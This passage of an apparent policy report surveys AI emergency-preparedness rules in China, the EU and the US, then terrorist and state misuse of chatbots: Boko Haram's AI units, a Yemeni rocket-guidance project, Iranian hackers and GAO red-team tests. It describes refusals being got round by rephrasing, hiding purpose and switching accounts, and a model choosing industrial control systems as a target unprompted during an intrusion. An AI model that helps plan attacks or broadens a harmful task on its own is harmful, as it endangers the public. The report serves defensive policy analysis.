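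### Chinese, European and American arrangements

China has gone furthest in treating AI as a national emergency risk. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, all of which require monitoring and prevention. China can also build on an established emergency system, whose four phases run from prevention to reconstruction.

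The standards body TC260 applied those phases to generative AI in guidance issued in September 2025. The guidance sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommends automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. In the same month, a separate non-binding framework added preventing loss of control as a principle of AI governance.

Zhang and colleagues write that China's existing measures mainly address harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes. They want developers to commit in advance to specific protective measures they will take if a model becomes dangerously capable. A voluntary Chinese framework from July 2025 already works somewhat like this, with "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that can stop further development or release.

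The European Union's Code of Practice names loss of control as one of four systemic risks that developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in another way that it meets the AI Act's binding requirements. Developers must define levels of risk, including at least one that no current model has reached, and estimate when they might pass the highest. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The Union postponed some of the Act's rules in July 2026, but the delay concerns high-risk uses of AI, which the Act treats separately from systemic risks.

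The Code's forecasts could give governments time to prepare, which neither American state law seems to do. But the Code's duties fall on companies, so it does not settle which government would order a shutdown if a company failed to contain its model.

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so the clearest duties come from the states. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which put nobody's life in danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

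A federal bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss of control is. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and external auditors, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and no reported provision gives an agency the power to contain a system in an emergency.

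### The case against planning

A sceptic could reasonably object that governments should not spend money preparing for an event that experts cannot define. Existing definitions differ so much that no single plan could suit them all. Stix and colleagues, who support preparation, worry that vague definitions will lead people to raise false alarms over minor incidents and make the public more sceptical of the subject. A badly defined trigger could also cause an unnecessary shutdown that does more harm than the AI system would have done.

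Planners reply that uncertainty is normal in their work. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that experts in counterterrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic preparedness prepare for threats without knowing their exact nature or timing. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because those experts can study many past attacks and outbreaks, whereas nobody has seen a severe loss of control over AI.

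Much of the preparation for losing control of an AI system would be useful even if the extreme scenarios never happened. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that debate has concentrated on extinction and abundance and has neglected the many possible futures in between. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Jackson expects AI agents to make such accidents more common. He cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies already using AI had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. He regards resilience as a competitive advantage as well as a safety measure, because a country that recovers quickly from ordinary AI accidents would keep more of the technology's economic benefits.

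Jackson's argument supports incident reporting, offline backups and limits on what agents can reach, all of which would also help against hackers or a failed software update. It is much weaker support for preparing for a Class 2 shutdown or Vermeer's electromagnetic pulses, which would be worthwhile only in the rarest and least understood cases. Governments could reasonably fund the first group of measures now. For the second, they could fund only research and efforts to agree on who would have the authority to decide whether to use them.

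## Boko Haram's use of chatbots

Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in north-east Nigeria, began using commercial chatbots in 2023, according to former members. Their accounts describe misuse rather than loss of control, because the chatbots mostly did what the users wanted. The movement was already very dangerous without AI. Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* reports that its insurgency, now in its 17th year, has killed more than 35,000 people and displaced over two million. The movement's two main factions, which are rivals, are the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with the Islamic State, and Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS).

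Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the University of Cambridge, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former Boko Haram members. She published her 93-page report, *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, in July 2026 and a Lawfare article on the subject, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, that December. She held the interviews in summer 2025 and early 2026, but the methods people described generally date from 2024 or earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How terrorist groups are using AI to gain an edge in battle*. The study therefore mostly covers models that developers have since replaced.

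### Who used the chatbots, and for what

The factions learned to use AI from other jihadists. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises findings that foreign operatives held repeated training sessions for ISWAP between 2023 and 2025, including one for about 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. ISWAP's trainers also supplied laptops and paid subscriptions. JAS received training through different contacts.

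Both factions then set up AI units of five to 20 people each, according to ASIS International. These units put questions to the chatbots, turned the answers into advice for commanders, and managed the accounts. Ordinary fighters generally had no access and passed their questions up the chain of command. The units used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek more or less interchangeably.

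The table gives the main kinds of task. The alternative explanations in the last column are not Juelich's.

| Task | What former members said AI did | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Identified captured equipment, helped to fix faults and made bombs more powerful | Experienced bomb makers or written manuals |
| Tactics | Suggested smaller and better coordinated attacks | Advice from foreign fighters |
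| Failed attacks | Reviewed what had gone wrong and proposed changes | Commanders' own experience |
| Operational security | Advised on surveillance and on watching the group's own camps | Informers and the group's internal police |
| Drones | Helped members learn to arm them | Trials that were already under way |

In the best-known example, Nigerian troops had dug trenches around their bases to stop attackers on motorcycles. After seeing motorcycles jump obstacles in a film, Boko Haram members asked a chatbot how to do it. Mechanics altered the motorcycles, and riders practised until they could mount a successful attack, although some died in practice. A former commander told Juelich that "Trial and error can kill you" and that AI "gives you accuracy". The trench attack only partly supports his claim, because the riders had the chatbot's instructions but still had to learn by trial and error.

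The chatbots sometimes refused requests about weapons or attacks. Former members said trained users could usually get around a refusal or ask their foreign trainers for help, and could switch accounts if a company blocked one. Juelich did not test whether these methods would work against the latest safeguards. All the uses she documented involved conventional weapons, though some former members were open to mass-casualty weapons.

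### How good the evidence is

Boko Haram's use of chatbots in its operations seems fairly well established. According to Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, Juelich has studied the movement for almost a decade. She interviewed each person about twice on average, which gave her some chance to notice inconsistencies. Members of two rival factions described similar units and training. The timing is also plausible, since the Islamic State's Khorasan branch reportedly began AI courses for its propaganda staff in 2023.

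However, Premium Times reviewed the report and found no forensic evidence, platform records or technical data linking the group to particular AI systems. Juelich briefed Anthropic and Google before publication. Google said its experts had reviewed the work and found the responses "neither specific nor detailed enough to result in misuse". In that statement, Google disputed how useful the answers were, but not that the group used Gemini. Meta said the research relied on older models, while Anthropic and OpenAI restated their rules and commitment to safeguards. Neither xAI nor DeepSeek replied to questions.

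According to a Bulgarian news report, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not say whether they had identified and closed the accounts involved. Their answer would be more informative than a general statement about safeguards. Any records the companies still have could show what the group asked, how often the model refused, and whether its answers contained anything the group could not have found through a web search.

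Without such records, the details depend on people's memories of events that were often more than a year old. Former members may exaggerate how capable their group was, or blame a machine for decisions that people made. The factions tightly restricted access to chatbots, so some interviewees may have received the advice without seeing the chatbot's answer. Enthusiasm may also have affected what they remembered. One told Juelich, "There is nothing we haven't received an answer on", although other members described chatbots refusing requests.

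The sample of 27 people, some of them commanders and technical specialists, is enough to describe how a unit worked, but not enough to estimate what share of the group's attacks involved a chatbot.

### Whether anyone died because of AI

No published evidence ties a particular death to Boko Haram's use of AI. Juelich does not claim that AI enabled any attack the group could not otherwise have carried out, and she says her study cannot determine whether AI measurably improved the group's capabilities. The study records former members' belief that AI made them more effective, but it does not compare AI with ordinary sources of information, so it does not measure how much AI added.

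A former ISWAP fighter said the group once sent 200 men into an attack and lost 60, then learned with the help of AI that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. At the same 30 per cent loss rate, a force of 20 would lose six men, so total losses would fall by 90 per cent even though each fighter faced the same danger. The advice was valuable only if the smaller force achieved nearly as much, and the anecdote does not show whether it did. An experienced foreign fighter might have given the same advice.

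Other changes could also explain better attacks. The Institute for Security Studies' *Boko Haram’s intelligence networks fuel its deadly resurgence* describes how both factions spy on their targets before offensives, partly through members who live as farmers, traders or artisans. The institute's *ISWAP’s use of tech could prolong Lake Chad Basin violence* reported that ISWAP was testing drones that could carry explosives, while otherwise using drones only for propaganda, surveillance and communication. AI may have sped up work that was already in progress.

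A researcher with good records of attacks could separate some of these causes by comparing fighting units that received AI advice with units that did not:

**effect of AI ≈ change in units with AI advice − change in units without it**

In an invented example, attacks by the first kind of unit killed ten people on average before the advice and 14 afterwards, while the average for the other units rose from ten to 13 over the same period. By the formula, AI accounts for one extra death per attack, compared with four in a simple before-and-after comparison. Even one could be too high, because the factions chose which commanders to train and may have picked the most capable. It could also be too low if the advice spread to the other units. Nobody has published the data needed for a real calculation.

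Evidence from elsewhere is also inconclusive. According to the same Bulgarian article, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI concluded in March 2026 that it was unclear how much current models had helped people misuse explosives, but that the help was probably limited.

### The CSIS case for gradual change

CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* came out on the same day as Juelich's report and predicts much less change. It argues that terrorist groups are usually conservative about technology because failure can expose a network, waste scarce money or kill its members. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the past decade, and a group with a reliable method has little reason to risk a new one. Most groups also lack engineers, and extensive testing makes them easier for the authorities to find. CSIS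 therefore expects AI to lower barriers and make existing tactics more efficient without creating new forms of terrorism.

The two accounts conflict most clearly over the speed and depth of adoption. In an interview in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, Juelich said adoption had been "much faster, more extensive and more systematic than we thought". A group that started using AI within months of ChatGPT's release, trained dozens of leaders and set up specialist units doesn't look very conservative. CSIS also expects the main result to be a modest improvement among lower-level attackers, but Juelich says the factions kept AI from their lower ranks and reserved it for the people who planned operations.

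This conflict is partly about what counts as a risky technology. CSIS is probably right that a cautious group would avoid an expensive system that might fail in battle. But a chatbot subscription is cheap, and a commander can ignore a bad answer if he recognises it. If failed experiments kill people, cautious groups should be especially interested in a tool they expect to reduce failures. CSIS's premise that groups have much to lose from failure can therefore explain why Boko Haram adopted AI quickly. CSIS also says terrorists tend to adopt products that are widely available, as chatbots were by 2023.

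The accounts are much closer on the effects of AI. Boko Haram still fights with guns, bombs, motorcycles and drones, and Juelich describes many small gains, not a new kind of attack. CSIS accepts that small improvements matter when a capable group already carries out many attacks, as Boko Haram does. An increase of two percentage points in the success rate would give a group that mounts 200 attacks a year four more successes, but would make almost no difference to a lone attacker who tries once.

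They also agree that safeguards are easier to get round than their designers hope. CSIS counted 368,944 text-generation models on Hugging Face in May 2026, any of which people could download and potentially adapt into an extremist chatbot. Most are probably useless for planning an attack, so the total is a poor measure of the danger, but it suggests that a group banned from every commercial service would have alternatives.

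It is less clear whether AI can compensate for incompetence. CSIS argues that many attacks fail because of stress, inexperience or poor logistics, and that AI cannot remove these constraints. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) makes nearly the same observation but concludes that better access to information can overcome these constraints. The trench attack supports a position between the two. Boko Haram's riders lacked information that a chatbot may have supplied, but the group also needed mechanics, a place to practise and men willing to risk their lives.

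People acting alone have fewer of these resources, and the evidence on their use of chatbots is mixed. The Indian Express describes research by Aaron Zelin of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, a think tank, on Americans and West Europeans suspected of supporting the Islamic State. Some had asked ChatGPT about targets and methods, but Zelin said none of these inquiries had led to a successful plot. In India, investigators of a November 2025 bombing in Delhi allege that the main suspect used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about making explosives. Even if this is true, it is unclear how much ChatGPT added to what he could find in the videos.

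Daniel Byman, who co-wrote the CSIS analysis, also wrote the editor's note to Juelich's Lawfare article. In the note, he writes that Boko Haram has used AI to "make itself more deadly", which is a stronger claim than Juelich makes in her report.

### Propaganda and recruitment

Until Juelich's study, most public evidence of terrorist AI use concerned propaganda. GNET (2025), from a research network on extremism and technology, described African terrorist groups' use of AI as emerging and unsophisticated, and noted that ISWAP used it to edit videos and written messages. Researchers had mostly relied on what groups posted online, which would not include a commander's private question about a broken weapon. They may therefore have been right about propaganda but missed most of what ISWAP was doing with AI.

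AI makes propaganda much cheaper to produce. A small group can translate a message into many languages, adapt it to different audiences, or produce a fake news bulletin without a presenter whom police could identify. After the attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, Islamic State supporters made a bulletin in which an AI-generated newsreader celebrated the killings. A group affiliated with al-Qaida has reportedly offered workshops on AI propaganda and a guide to radicalising recruits with chatbots. CSIS also expects terrorists to use AI to raise money through more convincing scams and fake charities.

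Cheaper propaganda doesn't necessarily win more recruits. A separate GNET analysis found little evidence that terrorist material online had surged, targeted new audiences better, or appealed more to the people who saw it. CSIS points out that most propaganda fails and that many people who see extremist material reject it. If the main obstacle to recruitment is a shortage of interested people, more videos will not remove it.

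Conversation could matter more than videos, because recruiters have often relied on personal contact, and a chatbot can answer questions, encourage a grievance and keep someone's attention for months. Rueben Dass, a researcher in Singapore, told DW that chatbots now give lone attackers some of the support that planners in conflict zones used to provide over social media. He doesn't think chatbots have replaced human recruiters. CSIS adds that most isolated people never become terrorists, so a chatbot conversation that came before an attack didn't necessarily cause it.

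### Why groups adopt AI differently

Broekaert and Clarke's *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* criticises the habit of treating all violent extremists as quick and skilful adopters of new technology. A comparison of the two largest jihadist movements supports this caution. Homeland Security News Wire's *Al‑Qaida and the Islamic State Are Both Adopting AI* finds that affiliates and supporters of both use AI for propaganda, recruitment, security and planning, but that each movement's approach reflects how it fights.

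The Islamic State's central aim was a caliphate it could hold and display immediately. It rewards people who produce visible results quickly, and many of its younger supporters readily try new tools. Al-Qaida expects a war of attrition lasting generations, in which endurance could defeat an enemy with better technology, and it approaches AI more deliberately. This comparison is based on propaganda, guides, strategic writings and documented uses of AI, so it may reflect how the movements think more than what their fighters do in private.

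ISWAP fits this comparison well, since Islamic State operatives trained it and helped it build a unit. JAS fits less well because it also found trainers and set up a unit, even though it is ISWAP's rival. Strategy may affect how eagerly a group adopts AI, but the group also needs contacts who can teach it, commanders who will listen to the advice, and someone to pay for the accounts. Both Boko Haram factions seem to have had all of these.

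How a group is organised also affects how much a defender can disrupt its use of AI. If a small unit controls every account, arresting its members could cut off a whole faction for a while. But the unit also trains commanders and keeps the methods in use after any one expert leaves. A scattered network of supporters has no central unit to arrest, but its members are less able to learn from one another's failures.

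Juelich infers in her report that similar training has probably reached other Islamic State affiliates, because the organisation shares technical skills across its branches. That is plausible, but interviews in one region can't confirm it. In her Lawfare article, she cites two further signs of the danger, the Houthis' use of an AI coding tool for a rocket and an American government test in which chatbots produced attack plans.

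### What Juelich wants companies and governments to do

Juelich mainly asks companies to test their safeguards against organised groups. The typical attacker she describes has a trainer, shares methods with colleagues, tries again after a refusal and switches to another account when a company blocks the first. A test in which one person types a dangerous question and records the answer would miss most of this. She also wants developers to involve specialists in terrorism and armed conflict, who know how such groups make decisions, and to pay more attention to logistics, communications and weapons repair. GNET (2026) similarly argues that companies' safety frameworks concentrate on catastrophic weapons, cyberattacks and rogue AI, and underrate ordinary terrorist misuse.

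She asks governments to treat terrorist use of AI as a present threat and to find out which groups have received training, how far the practice has spread, and what stronger models would add. Her report recommends similar fieldwork on other Islamic State affiliates, al-Qaida-linked groups and non-jihadist armed groups. Detailed policy is outside its scope, but it calls for closer cooperation among governments, companies and academics.

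Boko Haram used at least six companies' products, so if one company improved its safeguards, the group could take the same question to another. The companies would therefore have to share what they learned about suspicious accounts. Even then, many individual requests, such as how to jump a motorcycle, would look innocent, and the companies could not reasonably ban everyone who made them.

Large-scale monitoring would also produce many false alarms. Suppose 500 of a service's 500 million users belong to terrorist groups, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 450 terrorists and about 500,000 innocent people. If intelligence on trainers, payments and locations narrowed the search to 100,000 accounts, 400 of which belonged to terrorists, the same detector would flag 360 terrorists and about 100 innocent people, few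 enough for staff to check by hand.

These invented numbers may help explain why TIME published a call for partnerships between companies, which hold data on suspicious users, and governments, which hold classified intelligence. Such partnerships would give the state access to private chatbot conversations, and CSIS warns that counterterrorism with AI often carries substantial risks to privacy and civil liberties. A narrow search based on intelligence about a known group would probably be more accurate and less intrusive than scanning everyone. But it would do little against a lone attacker unknown to intelligence services, or a group that runs an open-weight model on its own laptop.

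## Retaliation by armed groups: the Houthi rocket case and Iran-linked hackers

An air strike or the killing of a leader gives an armed group a reason to strike back, often soon. AI may reduce the time and skill this takes, which could let more groups retaliate while they are still angry. The evidence for this is incomplete. The two main cases from 2026 are a weapons project in Yemen and the hacking operations of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Both involve AI, but the published accounts do not describe either as retaliation.

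### Why speed might matter

A threat that deters a group can stop working after the group is harmed. In the first section's example, the group holds back because it expects a penalty of 45 and a gain of only 30 from attacking. If an air strike kills its leader and its supporters demand a response, the gain might rise to 60. The group would then attack, even though the expected penalty is still 45.

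The urgency comes from the chance that anger will fade, or that people will no longer see a late attack as a response to anything. In a simple model, a group's motive halves over a fixed period:

**motive left = original motive × ½^(preparation time ÷ half-life)**

Suppose the motive's half-life is two months, and the group gives up once less than half remains. If preparation takes six months, only an eighth of the motive would be left, so the group never attacks. If AI cuts preparation to one month, 71 per cent remains and the attack goes ahead. Shorter preparation also gives the police less time to discover the plot and the group's leaders less time to reconsider.

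Anger fades more slowly in some groups. Al-Qaida, for example, plans for a war lasting generations. If anger had a half-life of five years, 93 per cent of it would remain after six months of preparation and 99 per cent after one month, so using AI to shorten preparation would make almost no difference. The argument therefore applies mainly to impatient or loosely organised groups.

Some evidence suggests that an attack can mobilise people within hours. Zee News' *Iran-linked hacktivist groups target US infrastructure after Feb 28 strikes* describes research by CloudSEK, a cybersecurity company, on hacktivists, who are hackers with a political cause. More than 60 groups aligned with Iran became active online within hours of the strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, and they set up a shared channel to coordinate and exchange targets. CloudSEK thought ideology motivated the groups more than direct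 orders from the state did. A group can announce itself online without damaging anything, so the number of active groups is a better measure of their eagerness than of their ability to do damage.

Hackers also retaliated before AI could have made much difference. After American strikes on Iran in June 2025, a hacking operation called Robert threatened to release compromising material about the Trump administration. Computer Weekly's *US CISA agency extends Iran cyber alert, warns of CNI threat* describes the threat as retaliation for the strikes and reports that the Revolutionary Guards backed the operation, but does not mention any use of AI.

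The evidence that AI reduces the skill required comes largely from companies that sell protection against such attacks. *Iran's hackers are building out an AI arsenal* (Sabin, 2026) reports that one such company, Claroty, used AI to recreate six months of manual research on a brand of refrigeration equipment in 28 minutes for about $6. Claroty's staff presumably knew what a correct answer looked like, which a group starting from nothing would not. In CloudSEK's demonstration, a person with no knowledge of industrial control systems used AI to find internet-exposed American systems in under five minutes. The demonstration does not measure how much AI helps an attacker, because finding a system is much easier than sabotaging it and Zee News mentions no comparison with an ordinary web search.

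Still, Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) treats lack of know-how as the main barrier to industrial sabotage. If that is right, even a partial reduction in the research required could matter to a group that wants to act quickly.

### The weapons project in northern Yemen

Anthropic described the Yemeni case in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on people it had caught misusing its Claude models. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers to develop guidance software. The cell was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version.

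Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, but within hours its members were asking Claude what had gone wrong, which suggests the test failed.

Claude's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests, but some got through, partly because the users hid what the software was for. Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to the cell and shared information with governments and other companies. It has also introduced new filters for requests about weapons and high-yield explosives. The bans stopped the cell from using Claude to write code, but it had already built simulation tools that work offline, so the bans may not have ended the project.

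It is hard to say how much Claude helped. Anthropic writes that it could see only part of the Yemeni programme, and that the users in its weapons development cases already had relevant expertise and access to hardware. Claude therefore seems to have replaced programmers more than rocket engineers. The failed test is weak evidence either way, since well-funded programmes also have failed tests and the fault may have been unrelated to the software.

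The cell probably had links to the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, but this is an inference by outsiders. Shalev (2026), in *Houthis Used AI To Build Weapons. CEO*, notes that Anthropic never uses the word "Houthi", although his headline does. He adds that the Associated Press wrote of users in "Houthi-held Yemen", a phrase that doesn't show who they worked for. JNS's *Anthropic reveals Yemenis vibecoding ballistic missile guidance* says the description of the long-range missile "likely refers to" the Houthis, who have fired ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The introduction to Berthier (2026), in *25 ans après le 11 septembre, les acteurs non-étatiques*, also describes the link as probable, while Juelich's Lawfare article treats it as fact.

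"Probably" seems about right, since it is hard to see who else could test-fire a guided rocket in territory the Houthis control. But a link could mean anything from a unit under Houthi command to contractors hoping to sell the movement a weapon. Anthropic says elsewhere in the report that it has "high confidence" that certain accounts are tied to Iranian security agencies, so its silence about the Houthis may mean that its evidence was weaker or that it had reasons not to publish what it knew.

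Anthropic gives no motive for the project and does not describe it as retaliation. The work was a sustained effort on several weapons at once, which looks more like building up an arsenal than a rushed reprisal. An armed movement would do that whether or not anyone had recently attacked it. The Houthis could use a finished missile to retaliate, but the case does not show that anyone turned to AI because they had been harmed.

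### Iranian state hackers

Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, usually called the Revolutionary Guards, is part of the country's armed forces, so its hackers work for the government even when they pose as independent activists.

In December 2026, Sabin reported that hackers known as CyberAv3ngers were building AI into the systems they use to run their operations. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company that calls them GreenJuliett, had tracked them for about nine months. It found signs that they had set up a tool for using several AI models through one interface, and it saw servers that were probably theirs communicating with servers hosting Claude. In October 2024, OpenAI had banned accounts linked to Iranian hackers who were using ChatGPT to research industrial equipment and write scripts. They seem to have moved from asking a chatbot for help to making AI a standing part of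 their operation.

In late November, Recorded Future also found active infrastructure that it described as "primed for use", but it saw no new targeting and has not established whether another attack is coming.

The French government is the main source for the link between the hackers and Iran's Revolutionary Guards. On 11 October, hackers took over refrigeration systems at about 700 sites across France, mostly supermarkets, and turned up the temperature overnight. At least 15 fires broke out. A French government report blamed Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of the Guards. American agencies had already identified this unit as CyberAv3ngers under another name, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *France Attributes Supermarket Refrigeration Sabotage to Iran's IRGC* (2026). A second wave in early November affected French blood banks and businesses in at least 11 European countries. Iran's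 foreign ministry rejected the French allegations as "baseless and malicious", according to WBJB's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026).

Nobody has shown that AI played a part in the refrigeration attacks. Recorded Future thinks CyberAv3ngers or an affiliate was probably responsible, but it has not independently linked the group's infrastructure to the attacks. An Israeli investigator told NPR that AI seemed to be helping Iranian hackers learn quickly how to manipulate such equipment. But experts told Reuters that the October attack looked easy, and the company behind many of the units said several were obsolete or ran outdated software, according to The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*. If it was easy, AI may have reduced the research the hackers had to do without enabling anything that was impossible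 before.

In a broader study in July, Recorded Future (2026) likewise concluded that AI had very likely sped up Iran's existing abilities without creating new ones. One of its analysts told Cybersecurity Dive that AI had "compressed the distance between intent and action" for Iran. That is close to the argument about retaliation, but Iran is a state that already employs trained hackers. A small group without trained hackers would have more to gain from the same tools, though it might be worse at using them.

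Sabin does not call the Iranian operations retaliation either. She describes geopolitical tension as a key driver and places the attacks within Iran's war with the United States. Sean Tufts of Claroty told her that geopolitics was increasing industrial hacking more than AI was. A country at war may attack its enemies' infrastructure to weaken them or frighten the public, without retaliating for any particular strike.

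The attack on France is even harder to explain as a reprisal. Shortly before it, a group calling itself Cyber Isnaad Front released a propaganda video with a taunt in French about protests over education. A group that wanted its attack seen as revenge would more likely have mentioned what it was avenging.

### State support and non-state groups

The French report lists Cyber Isnaad Front among several front groups through which Shahid Kaveh worked, all posing as vigilante hackers. In the spring, Cyber Isnaad Front had claimed responsibility for sabotaging an Israeli food plant. Profero, the security company that responded, attributed that attack to part of the Guards.

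Other groups are less clearly state creations. HSToday's *Escalating Cyber Attacks From Iran* reports that many Iranian hacktivist groups are believed to have direct or indirect ties to the Guards or other government bodies. According to Rapid7, a cybersecurity company, Iran divides cyber operations between the Guards and the intelligence ministry, with support from contractors, front organisations and fake online identities. The hacktivists CloudSEK observed after the February strikes seemed to be acting mostly on their own beliefs.

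The last column below is a rough guide to the evidence a government would need to prove its case for punishing Iran. It is not a statement of the law.

| Relationship to the state | Example | What the victim would need to show |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the state | Shahid Kaveh | The unit carried out the attack |
| Front group | Cyber Isnaad Front | The attack happened, and a state unit runs the front |
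| Sympathisers | Hacktivists who mobilised in February | Iran ordered, directed or knowingly helped with the attack |
| Supported movement | The Houthis | Iran ordered the attack or knowingly supplied the means |

The Houthis complicate even the last row because they govern territory and command something like an army. This makes them easier to threaten than a scattered group of hackers, but it also means Iran may see a strike on them as a strike on an ally.

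A state sponsor can give an armed group hardware, training, money and a safe place to work, which a chatbot cannot. If a sponsored group retaliates quickly and skilfully, investigators may struggle to tell whether AI or the sponsor made this possible.

### What small attackers have done with AI

The best evidence that AI can make up for a lack of skilled staff comes from attacks with no known connection to terrorism. Between December 2025 and February 2026, attackers used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in a campaign against several Mexican government organisations. Gambit Security discovered the campaign. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, then examined a January intrusion into a municipal water utility, according to Claw Times.

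Dragos called Claude "the primary technical executor of the intrusion". It also found that Claude had identified the utility's industrial control systems as a valuable target without anyone telling it to look for them. There is no reason to assume the attackers had extremist motives, but the case is relevant because the model did work that would otherwise have required specialists, including identifying a more dangerous target than the utility's office computers. With similar help, an angry group that only meant to embarrass a government might find a way into the systems that control its water supply.

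In another case Anthropic describes, a single French-speaking hacktivist used Claude in spring 2026 against European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and the companies that supply their software. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions, and then built a search service for exposing supporters of a political movement by name. Anthropic describes the hacktivist as politically motivated, but not as violent or as retaliating for anything.

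The hacktivist's success rate of at least one in three is impressive for one person, but Anthropic chose the most notable cases for its report, and others may have tried the same thing with Claude and failed. Stealing data also differs from sabotage, which requires understanding a physical process, and from a bombing, which requires people and materials at the site. Boko Haram already had the people and materials, which is one reason its use of chatbots is more worrying than a lone hacker's skill.

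None of these accounts includes a confirmed case of an extremist group using AI to retaliate. Robert retaliated with no reported use of AI, and the Yemeni cell that did use AI had no reported injury to avenge. The argument is therefore plausible but unconfirmed. The evidence of motive is better than the evidence that AI has enabled an attack that would not otherwise have happened.

### How a reprisal could start a war

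The Mexican and French-speaking attackers also make it harder to tell a small group from a government. Anthropic argues that sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind a cyberattack. The hacktivist ran the campaign for a month using stolen access to Claude, so the activity appeared to come from the rightful account holders.

In an invented example, a government has not adjusted its estimates for the effect of AI on small groups. Its analysts start by considering a state and a small group equally likely to be responsible for an attack. They believe a state's attacks look sophisticated 80 per cent of the time and a small group's only 5 per cent, so when a sophisticated attack occurs, they conclude that there is a 94 per cent chance a state did it. But if AI has raised the small group's figure to 60 per cent, the correct probability is 57 per cent.

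A state that hides behind front groups makes this mistake more likely. If Iranian sympathisers sabotaged a waterworks without Tehran's help, Iran would deny responsibility. But Iran routinely denies cyberattacks, including ones that other governments have traced to it, so few governments would believe this denial. RAND's players faced similar uncertainty about China, and some wanted to treat the attack as an act of war.

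Each mistaken strike could also provoke further reprisals. Let *r* be the average number of reprisals that each strike provokes, and *q* the share of them that the victim blames on the state and answers with another strike. If *r* × *q* is below 1, the expected total number of strikes, including the first, is:

**total strikes = 1 ÷ (1 − r × q)**

If each strike provokes two reprisals and the victim answers 20 per cent of them with force, the expected total is about 1.7 strikes. If AI doubles the number of reprisals to four, the total rises to five. At five reprisals per strike, *r* × *q* reaches 1 and the expected total grows without limit. These numbers are invented, and real governments run out of targets, money or public support. But the formula shows that better attribution and more restraint can offset an increase in reprisals. If the victim answered only 10 per cent with force, four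 reprisals per strike would again give a total of about 1.7.

Governments have so far kept *q* low for cyber sabotage. After the October attack, France took about four weeks to blame Iran publicly, and in the meantime people speculated about Russia and AI-powered hackers. French investigators relied on the attackers' digital infrastructure, similarities to earlier intrusions and traces of Farsi. The Farsi alone would be weak evidence, since an attacker can plant text in a foreign language. France then summoned the Iranian ambassador, said it would seek European sanctions, and opened a criminal investigation in which prosecutors requested international arrest warrants.

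That restraint may depend on the damage. The October attack mostly destroyed food. If a similar attack had killed hospital patients, the French government would probably have faced pressure to respond within days, long before its investigators had finished.

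## Tests of whether chatbots help plan attacks, and the rules proposed since

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits for Congress, got the four most widely used chatbots to help plan a terrorist attack. That July, Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit, reported that about a third of the answers it had collected from 27 AI models would help a terrorist. None of the testers intended to attack anybody, but they kept the chatbots' answers, so this evidence does not depend on anyone's memory, unlike the interviews with former Boko Haram members.

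### The GAO test

GAO chose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok using surveys and web traffic data, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). It tested each one once. It asked two, picked at random, to help plan a bombing meant to kill many people, and the other two to help plan an attack on the electricity grid meant to cause economic damage. It used the versions available to consumers at the time, which Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists as Claude 4, Grok 4, Gemini 3 Flash and the GPT-5 series.

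GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 18 November, reports that the office's prompts triggered safeguards on every platform, such as refusals, removed information or suspended accounts. The investigators got round them each time, and each platform produced its plan in less than 12 hours. GAO has not published the prompts or said which platform produced which plan. Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026) quotes Kevin Walsh, a GAO director, describing "rigorous internal debate" over whether to release the work at all.

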